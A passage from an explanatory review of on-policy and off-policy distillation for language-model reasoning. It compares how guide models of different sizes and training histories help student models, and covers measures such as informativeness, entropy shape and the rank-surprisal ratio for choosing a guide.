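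The 4B guide was 15 points stronger, yet its students finished 0.5 to 3.6 points behind. The paper describes the 4B guide's student as staying near 2% on AIME 2025 throughout training, but its results table gives 9.4% to 13.5% for that test. The table supports a modest disadvantage rather than a failure.

To explain the result, the team measured *informativeness*:

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\overline{\log g - \log \pi}\;\big|\;\text{correct}\,\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\,\overline{\log g - \log \pi}\;\big|\;\text{wrong}\,\big]$$

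Here $g$ and $\pi$ are the guide's and student's probabilities for a token that the student wrote, and the bar marks an average over the answer. If the average is −0.1 for correct answers and −0.3 for wrong ones, informativeness is +0.2 and the corrections favour correct answers. With the 4B guide, informativeness stayed below zero, so training tended to favour the student's wrong answers. With the 1.7B guide, it started below zero and later became positive, and the student's scores then rose.

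Wang and colleagues conclude that a good guide's reasoning must be "both advanced and bridgeable", meaning better than the student's but close enough for the student to reach from its own attempts. When they repeated the test with the ordinary Qwen3-1.7B, which its developer had already trained to answer questions, the ranking of the two guides reversed. The 4B guide's student averaged 34.4 over four contests and the 1.7B guide's student averaged 33.4, with most of the gap coming from one contest. The 1.7B guide's student had roughly caught up with its guide on three of the four contests, so it had little left to learn from that guide.

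### Compatible, and with something new to teach

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had reached a similar view from different experiments in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that a 4B guide trained with GRPO produced a better student than the standard Qwen3-4B did, although the two guides had similar scores. The GRPO guide, like the student, started from a base model, whereas the 4B guide in Wang and colleagues' study started from a model already trained to answer questions. A guide's training history may therefore matter more than its size.

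At the start of training, the better guide's 16 most likely tokens also overlapped more with the student's. But a compatible guide didn't always help. R1-Distill-1.5B gained nothing from R1-Distill-7B, a larger, higher-scoring model that DeepSeek had trained on the same data. It closed more than 80% of the gap to its guide when that guide was JustRL-1.5B, a copy of itself after reinforcement learning. Yaxuan Li and colleagues infer that a guide must have learned something the student's own training didn't cover.

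They then made JustRL-1.5B the student. Training it to match its own earlier version erased its gains from reinforcement learning, as one would expect. Training it to match R1-Distill-7B lowered its score almost as far, even though R1-Distill-7B had scored slightly higher than the student.

Low informativeness doesn't explain these failures, because R1-Distill-7B's corrections favoured a random correct answer over a random wrong one about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful guide. The guides in the two studies probably failed for different reasons, one because it was too unlike its student and the other because it had nothing new to add. Results also vary by task. In *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), some guides favoured wrong solutions over correct ones more than half the time, and doubling a guide's size reduced that rate by only a few percentage points.

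Having the student copy 200,000 of the guide's written answers before token-by-token correction brought it closer to the guide's way of reasoning and improved its final scores. A guide can also finish the student's text, as in AggreVaTeD. When a guide took over after 1,000 tokens of a long answer, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but the advantage was only 2 points when it took over after 16,000 tokens.

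### Guides that are wrong but useful

If a guide needs to have learned something new, that could be how to solve more of the training problems. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, using two students and two guides for each. They chose 7,000 problems that both guides had answered wrongly and 7,000 that both had answered correctly, and trained the students on each set separately. The table shows how each student's average score on six mathematics contests changed.

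| Student | Guide | Guide failed every problem | Guide solved every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | +1.2 | +0.2 |

This is possible because the guide never has to produce a solution. Its corrections can encourage sensible steps in the student's attempt even when the guide would get the final answer wrong. The team judged each guide on one attempt per problem, so a guide might have solved some of the problems it failed if given another try.

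Shiping Yang and colleagues argue that the student learns where to consider more than one continuation. At most points in a calculation only one continuation makes sense, but at a few the solver could choose between methods. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability across possible continuations, is high at those few points. They call the rise and fall of entropy along an answer its *entropy shape*, and measure how well the student's shape matches the guide's by their correlation. This correlation rose with the student's scores in successful runs, but in failed runs it started high and soon levelled off.

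One experiment tested for cause and effect by giving one model another's entropy shape without changing the order of its preferences. For example, if a model gives "slow", "long" and "great" probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, doubling the temperature changes them to about 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14, which keeps the order but makes the choice more open. A student trained to match its own unaltered preferences learns nothing, but R1-Distill-1.5B gained 2.2 points when it trained to match its own preferences with JustRL's entropy shape. It gained 4.8 points when it trained to match JustRL itself. The rest of the benefit presumably comes from which tokens the guide prefers.

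Wrong solutions can also be useful as plain text. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write 48,000 solutions to 3,000 problems, then trained students on either the 22,222 correct solutions or the 25,778 wrong ones. On mathematics tests, students trained on wrong solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on correct ones. They even improved on the problems whose wrong solutions they had copied, where Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on correct solutions. Most of a wrong solution is still an orderly attempt at the problem, and the students evidently learned more from the attempt than from the final answer.

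Correct solutions were still slightly better in mathematics, and other studies disagree about whether to discard wrong ones. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), which assumes that the guide's reasoning is hidden, trained better students on unfiltered data. It also cites one study in which correct solutions did better and another in which shuffling or deleting steps did more harm than wrong answers. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), showing the guide a wrong solution beside a correct one made its corrections more useful on two hard contest questions but less useful on simpler tests. These results don't make it safe for a student to copy errors in medicine or law, where users often need the stated fact itself.

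### Transfer to other tasks, prompts and model families

Yu and colleagues trained their student models only on mathematics, but the models usually improved in other subjects. After training on correct solutions, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 16.2% to 29.6% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 19.8% to 29.4% on a programming test. Qwen2.5-7B gained 24 points in programming but lost 3 on the science questions.

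In the LUFFY experiments described earlier, by contrast, copying mathematical solutions lowered scores in other subjects by about ten points or more. The students' starting points may explain the difference. Base models such as Qwen3-4B-Base answer questions poorly before this training, so learning to work through a problem helps them in almost every subject. LUFFY's student started with better scores in other subjects, so its scores had more room to fall. But the guides and tests also differed, so this explanation remains a guess.

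*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traced sentences in students' answers to new questions to see what carries over from the guide. Some sentences were typical of the guide but not of the student before training. These appeared mostly early in the reasoning and more often in correct answers, which suggests that students reuse the guide's way of starting a problem.

Studies disagree about how varied the training problems must be. Yu and colleagues found that students that copied many solutions to 500 problems did about as well as students that copied a few solutions to each of 16,000. Wang and colleagues, who used token-by-token correction, got better results from more problems with one attempt each than from fewer problems with eight. Yu's students learned from the guide's solutions, which can vary even for a single problem, whereas Wang's learned from their own attempts, which may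 all fail in similar ways on the same problem.

Yaxuan Li and colleagues also improved a student's results by keeping its problems the same but changing the instructions to those used in the guide's training. Using problems from the guide's training helped too, but it made the student's answers less varied, so they suggest mixing in other problems. A trainer rarely knows which problems a commercial guide was trained on, but can try several sets of instructions.

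Token-by-token methods usually need a shared vocabulary, so nearly all their evidence comes from related models. The 55 pairs of guides and students provide better evidence about guidance across families. Coming from the same family does not guarantee a good match. DeepSeek-R1 and four of the five Qwen guides were better guides for Llama-3.1-8B than Nemotron-Super was, even though Nemotron-Super is descended from Llama.

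### What to measure before paying for guidance

A trainer can test how well a guide's text suits a student without access to the guide's probabilities, because the student is the trainer's own model. The simplest measure is the average negative log-probability, or *surprisal*, that the student assigns to a sample of the guide's text. Low surprisal means the text is familiar to the student, but the student learns little from very familiar text.

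Yuming Yang and colleagues therefore combine surprisal with rank, which is a token's position in the student's list of likely next tokens. Their *rank-surprisal ratio* is

$$\frac{\sum_t \min(\mathrm{rank}_t,\, 100)}{\sum_t -\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and lower is better. A token with a probability of 0.5 that ranks first has a ratio of 1/0.69, or 1.4. One with a probability of 0.1 that ranks second has 2/2.3, or 0.9. One with a probability of 0.001 that ranks 60th has 60/6.9, or 8.7. The measure thus favours text that the student wouldn't usually write but would readily consider.

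The table shows how well several measures ranked the 11 guides, averaged over the five students. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Measure | What the trainer needs | Rank correlation with results |
|---|---|---|
| Guide's size | Published figures | 0.01 |
| Guide's own score | Benchmark results | 0.23 |
| Surprisal | Sample text and the student | 0.49 |
| Surprisal given only the preceding sentences | Sample text and the student | 0.51 |
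| GRACE | Sample text and the student's gradients | 0.59 |
| Quality score based on word frequencies | Sample text | 0.65 |
| Rank-surprisal ratio | Sample text and the student | 0.86 |

The ratio's large lead depends partly on capping ranks at 100. With a cap of 50, its correlation falls to 0.70. All the evidence in the table comes from mathematics.

The team also used the ratio to choose among six guides, based on 200 solutions from each. Judging by the published scores, it selected Qwen3-30B-Thinking for every student. That was the best choice for three students and within two points of the best for the others. But Qwen3-30B-Thinking was also the highest-scoring guide, so choosing the strongest guide would have given the same result. The ratio was more clearly useful for choosing the best of 33 solutions to each problem. Qwen3-14B scored 78.6 when trained on solutions chosen this way,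 compared with 70.2 for a random choice and 77.4 for the best single guide. The drawback is that the trainer must obtain all 33 solutions to each problem.

The other measures did better in the studies that introduced them. GRACE is based on the updates that the guide's text would make to the student, and favors text that is varied but doesn't require large changes. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) reports that choosing a guide this way beat using the strongest guide by 7% on GSM8K and 2% on MATH. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) measures surprisal with only the nearby text as context, and the resulting ranking of guides was the same with 200 prompts as with all 817. The wider pool of 11 guides may have been a harder test, because it included some whose text was familiar but taught little.

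*From Weeks to Hours* (2026) reduces the work further by scoring only the first tokens of each guide's text, so no guide has to write full solutions. The method picks the guide whose text has the lowest loss under the student, so it may also favour text that is too familiar to the student.

To choose among white-box guides, Shiping Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between each guide's entropy shape and the student's before training. This measure identified the best of five guides for both students, and its rank correlation with the gains over all ten pairs was 0.98. Choosing the largest guide instead would have lowered either student's score by more than ten points. The guides with the lowest correlation produced the largest gains, which seems to contradict the case for familiar text. But all these guides were competent models closely related to the students, so a difference was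 likely to be something worth learning. A guide that produced random text would also have a low correlation, but the student would learn nothing useful from it.

A small pilot run directly measures how well a guide helps a student. At the illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 200 solutions of 9,000 tokens cost $18 per guide, and 5,000 cost $450. But a short pilot can mislead. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, students of the weaker guides improved fastest at first on MATH-500 but then levelled off, especially on harder problems. A pilot should therefore include problems as hard as those the student will eventually face, and use the same limit on answer length. In OpenAI's test of hidden reasoning, whether summaries or full traces made the better student on ExploitBench depended only on the length limit.
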